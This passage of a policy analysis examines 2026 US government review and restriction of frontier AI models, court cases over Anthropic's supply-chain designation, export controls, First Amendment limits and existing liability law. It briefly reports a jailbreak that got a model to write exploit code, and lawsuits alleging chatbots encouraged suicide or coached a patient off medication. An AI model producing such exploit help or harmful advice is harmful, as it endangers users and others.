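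In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. In a public statement that month, Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them made no sense, and that the California law the company had supported exempted smaller developers.

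A company can believe its own warnings and still profit from the rules it asks for. The AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* grants that Sam Altman of OpenAI was probably sincere about safety when he asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023, but notes that licensing would still have favoured his company. The important question is who bears the compliance costs of the rules a company supports. California's law puts its heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, which included Anthropic and excluded nearly every start-up, and this counts against Sacks's argument. The 10²⁵ threshold that he attributes to Anthropic's later draft bill would count in his favour if the bill has no revenue test.

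The FRONTIER Act is a similar case. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, cites the Washington Examiner as reporting that OpenAI's lobbyists back provisions of the bill. Yet the bill would require only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier, and OpenAI would be one of the few. The newsletter makes a better point when it warns that a shortage of verifiers could hold back a company growing past the threshold. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the Government Accountability Office would have to examine the verifier market's capacity, barriers to entry and independence every year.

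Capture can also make a regulator more lenient. CAISI needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", after which many would presumably return to the industry. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it. Higher pay and a ban on joining a company soon after reviewing its models would both help, though a ban would make recruitment even harder.

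There is some evidence of pressure in this direction. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent a letter about the reports to two White House officials that month. By November CAISI's staff were informally reporting to an office of the White House, according to the Associated Press, and critics feared that officials might soften findings to please technology companies. None of this proves that a company got a finding changed. But outsiders can't check for capture when the findings are secret, so publishing them with dangerous details removed would be an easy safeguard.

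### Limits that Congress could write into the law

Safety proponents can answer the fear that a review office's powers will grow by naming the risks in the statute. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would keep officials from using the emergency power against a model that gives biased or offensive answers. Officials would have to persuade Congress to widen that definition. The American AI Security Act also names its risks, but it lets the Commerce Department decide by rule which models are covered, so officials could extend review to smaller developers without Congress. Naming risks in the statute is a limited safeguard, because Congress can widen the law itself, as it did in most of the expansion of the investment committee's powers.

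Congress could also give the office an expiry date, as Hawley and Blumenthal do with their seven-year limit. Supporters would then have to win a vote to keep the office open, instead of critics having to win one to close it. But renewal can become routine. Several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire in 2005, and Congress kept extending them until the last few lapsed in 2020. An expiry date is more useful if the office has to publish what it found and how long each review took, so that members can judge its work. Obernolte, however, told colleagues that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Good researchers also may not join an office that could soon close.

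To prevent overlap, a law could name one reviewing body and make its decision final for the whole government. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government-run assessment could be quicker than building a market of private assessors, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover. But no single agency has all the necessary knowledge. The NSA knows about cyberattacks, and the Energy Department has nuclear expertise and supercomputers. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to build some of its weapons tests with Energy or Homeland Security in any case. One body could still deal with the developer and borrow specialists from other agencies, which would spare companies the conflicting demands of 2026.

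The choice of department to house that body would affect how it develops. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce exists to promote business and might go easy on developers. A security agency would have less reason to be lenient, but it would also do more of its work in secret, making it harder to notice if its remit expanded.

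## How officials used their discretion in 2026, and what limits it

Even a small review office that kept to its original task would have the power to delay a company's main product. Critics expect officials to use that power for political ends, helping companies that please them and punishing those that don't. Developers would then try to win officials' favour, using effort that could have gone into making their models safer.

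Officials could get this result just by threatening to delay a release. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a day and officials can hold it back for 30 days. The developer could lose up to $600 million, so it has a reason to make almost any concession that costs less, including keeping quiet about a policy it dislikes. Clear standards weaken the threat, because a company that meets them can expect to win in court. But if the standard is a general concern about national security, a judge can't easily tell whether officials delayed a model out of caution or to punish its developer.

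The administration had no statute for reviewing AI models in 2026, but it pressured developers several times. If politics drove those decisions, we would expect officials to have treated similar companies differently or given reasons that fit badly with their actions.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The year's first dispute was over a military contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions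 for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth made the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. CGTN (2026) reported that no American company had publicly received the designation before.

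Hegseth relied on two statutes. A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Anthropic challenged the use of the procurement law in a California district court and the use of FASCSA in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive one determination, dated March 3, until March 19.

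The two courts judged the same events differently. The California court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and penalized it without due process. By then the government's lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it. They argued instead that officials could not trust a company with an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The judge noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger, and that his department kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

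On September 25 the appeals court upheld the FASCSA order. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found no connection between the order and Anthropic's public advocacy, and concluded that the department acted because the company had refused a contract term. The majority also held that the department's failure to follow FASCSA's required procedure was harmless error.

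Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. They agreed that the department could reasonably fear that a refusal during a military operation would lead to deaths. The California court had examined what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It found that the agency had been using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model and that the company had worked promptly to fix the problem.

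Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case after a 2–1 appeals ruling. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The administration's public justification is that the military, not its suppliers, should decide how it fights. CGTN quoted Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying in April that control over military operations lies with the president and the department, "not a tech company". That month the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation during the case. In weighing the harms, the court saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side, as quoted by MeriTalk.

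Even the California judge agreed that the department may choose its own suppliers. But that doesn't explain why a company that makes engines for the Air Force should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. The ban on unrelated business is the best evidence that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. They did so without any power over the release of models, so the case is more useful for judging what these officials were willing to do than for judging review itself.

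### The May draft and the June export controls

On May 21 the White House pulled a draft executive order on AI and cybersecurity and began revising it around voluntary sharing of models, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026). Press reports, which the White House did not confirm, said that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied by phone. Officials exercised no legal power over any developer, so developers had nothing to appeal. If the reports are right, though, a few well-connected people had a say in the rules, while smaller companies did not.

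NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the order Trump signed on June 2 relied on voluntary cooperation. But ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

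At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The directive was an "is-informed letter", a notice telling a company it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department claimed two powers. One, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for that concern.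 But officials had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

The government published neither the directive nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, passed on reports that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that the White House feared Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

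Anthropic later said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, officials restricted one company's product for an ability that its rivals were selling without restriction. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in that result.

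Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls on its models. On June 26 Commerce let selected American organizations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days, which is how long the controls lasted, while other accounts count the 19 days until Fable's users regained access on July 1.

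Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers could not learn from that phrase how to avoid the same treatment.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to its models, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and significant computing power. These measures may well improve security, but they are also the kind of concession that critics expect from a company whose main product depends on the goodwill of officials.

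The Next Web (2026) reported that one customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on June 23 to challenge the order. It argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The company dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case did not resolve whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

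Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute. The timing and the treatment of rival models support that suspicion. However, the complaint came from Amazon, officials lifted the controls within three weeks, and OpenAI soon came under pressure too.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch. On June 26, at the government's request, the company released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement, which called this a "short-term step" toward wider availability. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the restriction lasted two weeks.

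No official cited a law or published a reason for the delay to GPT-5.6. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but Anthropic's models had been offline for two weeks by then. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, suspects that developers thought resisting would be worse for them than complying.

OpenAI got a gradual launch by agreement, whereas Anthropic had to recall a product three days after releasing it, although Anthropic says it too had worked with the government for weeks before its launch. The difference looks like unequal treatment but doesn't prove it, because nobody outside the process can compare what the officials knew about each model.

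In August the White House finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for. On August 3 it said it had met the deadline, but it would not reveal what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the document with industry representatives. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

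The framework's legal basis is Executive Order 14409, and a developer's recourse is to decline to take part. A company can't weigh that choice properly without knowing the terms. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies left out of the briefing might stay out of the reviews because they didn't know the terms. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who got a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) said that open-source developers largely missed the preview, and a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document.

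Secrecy makes sense for the tests themselves, but much less for the rules about which models need testing and how long testing takes. A large company that knows those rules can plan its launches around them, while a smaller rival that doesn't know them has to guess.

Even a friendly government had to ask for access to unreleased models. Bloomberg reported in September that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. The policy hindered Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would have access again. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles III for making the conversations possible.

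The administration was still relying on voluntary commitments in December. Six companies that had signed an accord on AI safety were to hire outside auditors by December 31 and aim to have board committees check their compliance by January 31, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Asking for outside auditors is reasonable, but no statute requires them, so a company that refuses has to guess what the consequences might be.

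### Two readings of the same events

Juan Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He dislikes drug-style approval for AI models and expects it to bring favouritism and delay. But he thinks an informal system may be worse, because a formal agency has to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasoning and allow appeals, and Congress can see what it is doing. Anthropic had to bargain in private over a restriction it couldn't have foreseen. He therefore wants Congress to write a narrow statute with checks on the regulator.

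De Mooy also wants a public process, but she starts by accepting that security review before release is reasonable in principle. She proposes that developers, their customers and members of Congress should be able to answer five questions about any scheme:

- What makes a model subject to review?
- How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who decides which organizations get early access, and by what criteria?
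- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public learn, and when?

The summer's decisions do badly on all five. The June order sets a 30-day limit, but De Mooy points out that nobody outside government knew when the 30 days began or what happened when they ended. About 100 organizations had early access to restricted models, and officials published no criteria for choosing those organizations. She wants the law to require release when the time runs out unless officials invoke a specific legal power in writing. She would also require written reasons, an appeal to another authority and yearly public statistics on reviews.

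De Mooy argues that officials could publish the triggers for review without revealing their tests. Export rules for encryption used to specify a key length in bits, so a company could tell whether it needed a licence even though the government's methods stayed classified. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could give every developer the same notice without a new law, by publishing a control in a temporary category that export rules already provide for new technologies.

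A public trigger is harder to write for jailbreaks because the industry has no agreed way to rate their severity. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the reported jailbreak would score low for added ability, and officials using this scale would have had little reason to recall the model.

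A statute alone would not prevent political misuse, as the Pentagon case shows. FASCSA already required a procedure, but officials skipped it and the appeals court excused them. Wording also mattered, since the government lost under the procurement law, which requires an "adversary", but won under FASCSA, which covers "any person". A review law would therefore restrain officials only if it defined the dangers narrowly and judges enforced its procedures.

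Politics could also affect the testing that a statute relies on, because CAISI reports informally to the White House. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the centre had no permanent head in November, though some observers thought closer ties with the president could bring it more money and influence.

Officials could also ignore a new review law and keep using export controls. To prevent this, Congress would have to rule out other ways of restricting models, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do for emergency restrictions. Otherwise, developers could face formal review and informal pressure at the same time.

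Anthropic reached a conclusion similar to De Mooy's on the day it lost access to its own models. It objected to the directive but repeated that "the government should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a fair and transparent statute. The events of 2026 are strong evidence against giving officials open-ended power, but much weaker evidence against giving them limited power.

### Whether releasing a model is protected expression

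A law that required permission before release would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts would first have to decide whether releasing a model counts as expression, a question the Supreme Court has not answered.

The closest precedents involve computer code. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his encryption program. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in 1999 that his source code was expression and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

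*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more helpful to the government. An appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly expression, but it upheld an order against posting the program online because the law targeted what the program did. Such laws face a more lenient test. They must serve a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting much more speech than necessary.

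A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, so they seem less like speech than Bernstein's program does. But developers choose how a model answers questions, and those choices resemble an editor's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), however, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

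The government could probably defend review of a model that a company runs as a paid service more easily than review of an open-weight model, because posting weights for anyone to download looks much more like publishing. This is awkward for safety proponents, since a check before release is most useful for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are posted.

Whether the law held up in court would also depend on the reasons officials could give for holding back a model. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid concerns what the model does. But if officials could also hold it back for biased or unpatriotic answers, they would be judging ideas, and the law would very likely fail.

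### Prior restraint and the safeguards for licensing

American courts are especially hostile to restrictions that apply before publication, known as prior restraints. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers, though it suggested the government could block publication of troop ships' sailing dates. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint.

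The closest legal parallel to blocking the release of a dangerous AI model may be *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that a judge might accept a restraint on technical knowledge that could be used to kill many people, but only if others have not already released it.

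A licensing scheme that affects expression can be lawful if it limits officials' discretion. *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a case about a civil rights march, requires "narrow, objective, and definite standards" for granting a permit. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires procedural safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must go to court to prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must be able to rule promptly.

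The Supreme Court indicated what counts as prompt in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971). It read a customs law on obscene imports as requiring the government to start a court case within 14 days of seizing the goods and the court to decide within 60 days of the filing.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for large gatherings in parks did not need all the *Freedman* procedural safeguards, because it took no account of what people would say. It still needed adequate standards that a court could enforce. A narrow AI review might qualify for the same treatment, but Congress would take a risk by relying on that.

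### Why an agency would need authority from Congress

The president can't create a licensing system by executive order alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political importance. Deciding which frontier models Americans may use is probably such a power.

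Export law doesn't clearly provide that authority. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had consistently held that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The department took that position in three advisory opinions, the latest from 2014. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the department regulate such access, which suggests that some members thought it lacked the power.

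These limits may be weaker in practice than on paper. In the FASCSA case, the appeals court resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge agencies. Companies can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their authority, but those claims are harder to win.

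### How two bills measure up

The American AI Security Act would make developers wait for the NSA, and Anthropic's draft bill would send emergencies to a judge. Both would give the government clear authority from Congress, but they differ in how well they meet the other safeguards. The June directive provides a comparison.

| Safeguard | June 2026 directive | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
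|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | None published | Names the dangers, but Commerce decides which models to cover | Lists the dangers, with thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion |
| Prompt decision | No time limit reported | At most 60 days, after which the developer may release | No deadline for the judge reported |
| Judicial review | Limited by export law | No special appeal reported; probably an ordinary lawsuit | A judge decides before any halt |
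| Burden on the government | No; the company needed a licence | No; the developer must carry out the NSA's recommendations or sue | Yes; Commerce must persuade the judge |

The American AI Security Act's greatest strength is its deadline, because officials can't block a model by doing nothing. Its weakness is that, when the NSA finishes on time, the developer has to carry out the recommendations even if it thinks they are mistaken, and a court would consider the dispute only if the developer sued. In the customs case, the government had 14 days before it had to go to court, while here the NSA could use 60 days before a lawsuit began. Congress could fix this by making the NSA go to court within a week or two if a developer rejects its recommendations.

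Anthropic's draft comes closer to what *Freedman* requires, and it leaves ordinary releases alone. The First Amendment would still limit it, because a judge's order can also be a prior restraint, as it was in the Pentagon Papers case. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would be the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it would make every developer of an advanced model get permission before release.

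Suing after the government has acted is often too slow to help an AI company. Anthropic waited 27 days for a preliminary order against the Pentagon's designation and six months for the California court's final ruling, while the export controls on Fable lasted 18 days. A hearing before any halt would protect a developer far better, but people could keep downloading a dangerous open-weight model while the judge considered the evidence. Federal courts already handle similar emergencies with temporary restraining orders, which normally expire within 14 days if the other side has had no chance to respond. A review law could likewise stop a release for a few days and let the restriction continue only if the government then proved its case.

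## Which existing laws already apply to AI harms

Many critics oppose giving officials the power to restrict AI models before release, partly because a developer that sues over a restriction often wins too late for it to matter. They also argue that the law already forbids the harms reviewers would look for. Fraud is a crime whether a swindler writes the letters himself or uses a chatbot. An employer that rejects applicants for being over 40 breaks the same statute whether a manager or a program makes the decision. These critics want regulators to enforce existing laws and Congress to fill the gaps that real cases expose, without telling developers how to build their models.

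Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no legislature creates separate rules for making hammers. Perault works on AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned against SB 1047. He notes that no single law governs how companies build computers, and that Congress did not burden the basic protocols behind websites and email, yet people who broke the law online were still held responsible. He also argues that rules on model development would not help convict a criminal who uses AI for fraud.

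The comparison has a weakness because everyone knows what a hammer can do, while even the developer of a new frontier model has to test it to learn what it can do. Lawmakers also regulate how companies make some tools, such as cars and explosives, rather than only punishing people who misuse them.

*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* is a16z's later and more careful version of the argument. Under its proposal, Congress would confirm that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law all apply when someone uses AI. The Justice Department and other enforcers would then study how those laws work in AI cases and recommend specific fixes. New rules would address only marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do. Agencies would get the money, staff and technical expertise to bring cases.

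The case for relying on existing law is more persuasive when it gives someone the job of looking for gaps than when it only claims that the law is adequate. AEI's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* offers a practical reason to start with existing law. One tracking company counted 636 state bills on AI in 2024, and legislators had 444 more pending before the end of January 2025. The article considers many of them badly thought out.

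The roadmap also suggests that a federal technical office test models for national security dangers, such as the ability to help with a biological attack or evade human control. So even Andreessen Horowitz accepts that the government should test what models can do, but it differs from Gottheimer and Schiff on whether a release should wait for the results.

### What federal agencies said in 2023

Opponents of new AI rules often quote Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden and wanted tougher enforcement against technology companies. She said in April 2023, in a release still on the FTC website, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The Cato Institute quotes the same words approvingly but credits them to Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

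Khan was announcing the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, in which the heads of four agencies (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues) declared that their existing powers cover automated systems just as they cover other practices. As examples, they noted that the Justice Department had told a court that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening software, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had explained how disability law applies to hiring software. In its own announcement, the CFPB (2023) noted that lenders can't use the complexity of their models as an excuse for failing to explain why they refused someone credit. That rule is old, but it affects how lenders choose and design their models.

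The statement had no legal force, and it described the plans of officials who have since left. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC later deleted its guidance on bias in hiring software. On April 23, 2025, President Trump directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, the legal theory behind most discrimination claims against software. The statutes remain, but federal officials have given up part of their enforcement.

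### Consumer protection

The FTC can act against most businesses that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. To prove deception, it has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. To prove unfairness, it has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it.

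The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before anyone is harmed. Chopra and colleagues note that the agency had warned companies that releasing AI without first assessing and reducing its risks may break the law. Critics of review can therefore fairly say that a duty to test before release already exists in some form. However, developers would learn what that duty requires only when the FTC sued them.

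The FTC usually orders a company to stop the unlawful practice. In several cases it has also made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. The agency has less power to obtain money, because the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that it can't go straight to court for refunds under its main statute. It can seek fines mainly from companies that break an earlier order or a specific rule. State attorneys general enforce similar statutes, many of which also let consumers sue.

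The FTC's case against Rytr shows how much enforcement depends on who runs the agency. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could turn a few words into a detailed customer review. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that this feature gave users the means to deceive shoppers, and that some users had generated thousands of reviews. That December it issued a final order barring Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. On December 22, 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. The commissioners concluded that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

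Perault's principle supports the reversal, because the people who post fake reviews are the ones deceiving shoppers. But if the FTC applies that principle consistently, consumer protection law offers little recourse against a developer whose tool other people misuse.

### Discrimination

Federal law forbids discrimination in employment, housing and credit. A plaintiff can prove it by showing either that somebody intended to discriminate or that a neutral-looking practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate without a good enough business reason. The second approach, called disparate impact, works well for claims about software because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent. Job applicants can sue regardless of what the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decides to do, and a court can order back pay and make the defendant change its practices.

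The most closely watched AI case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination the next year but let the rest continue. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she accepted Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed over to it their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates, an argument that gets stronger as the software makes more of the decisions itself.

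In 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other older applicants across the country that they could join the case. On March 6, 2026, she ruled that job applicants can bring age claims based on disparate impact, according to HR Dive (2026). She relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding view of the statute, and the agency's new leaders could revise that view. On June 22 she let most of the remaining claims proceed, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

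The June ruling also lets people outside the state sue under California law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress that the judge has not ruled on the merits. A Workday spokesperson says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools look only at qualifications.

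*Mobley* is good evidence that existing law can apply to an AI supplier as well as to the business that uses its product. Private plaintiffs can also pursue cases after federal agencies lose interest. But more than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### Negligence and product liability

Injured people, or the families of those who die, can sue for damages. In a negligence case, they have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In some product liability cases, they can win without proving carelessness if they show that a product's defective design or inadequate warning caused the injury.

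In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that product liability law did not apply. In May 2025 the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design and let the case continue. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, about fifteen months after the suit was filed. No appeals court decided whether a chatbot is a product, so the next defendant can make the same argument.

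OpenAI faces a growing number of similar claims. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's response that his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product contributed to his death. The article still listed the case among those OpenAI faces in late 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on October 16. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that they combine product liability and negligence with claims such as invasion of privacy and aiding suicide.

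A suit from October 27 shows how plaintiffs try to prove a design defect. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medicine without a doctor's approval. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Under those rules, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance against regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and could have built one for prescriptions.

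Causation will be harder to prove. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that the medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused the woman's death. OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint in court, but a spokesman called the circumstances heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognizing urgent situations.

Other plaintiffs seek damages from OpenAI for harm its users did to other people. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT either failed to connect the warning signs in the accused gunman's messages or was never designed to recognize them. Her suit is closer than the others to the misuse that worries safety proponents. If she wins, developers will have a reason to watch for violent users, but she must first establish that OpenAI owed a duty to a stranger.

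Courts will also have to divide responsibility between companies. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how anyone would distinguish a fault in the underlying model from a mistake by the business that built an application on it. He would by default govern AI applications with existing law, sector by sector, but he also supports independent testing of frontier laboratories and mandatory reports of serious incidents.

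A review law could reduce the protection that lawsuits provide. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most product liability claims under state law. *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that devices cleared through the lighter process do not get this immunity. The article describes a compromise proposed by the law professor Catherine Sharkey, in which courts would ask whether a claim rests on information about risk that the regulator had not considered. Congress could avoid the problem for AI models by stating in any review law that passing review is no defence.

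### Computer crime and fraud

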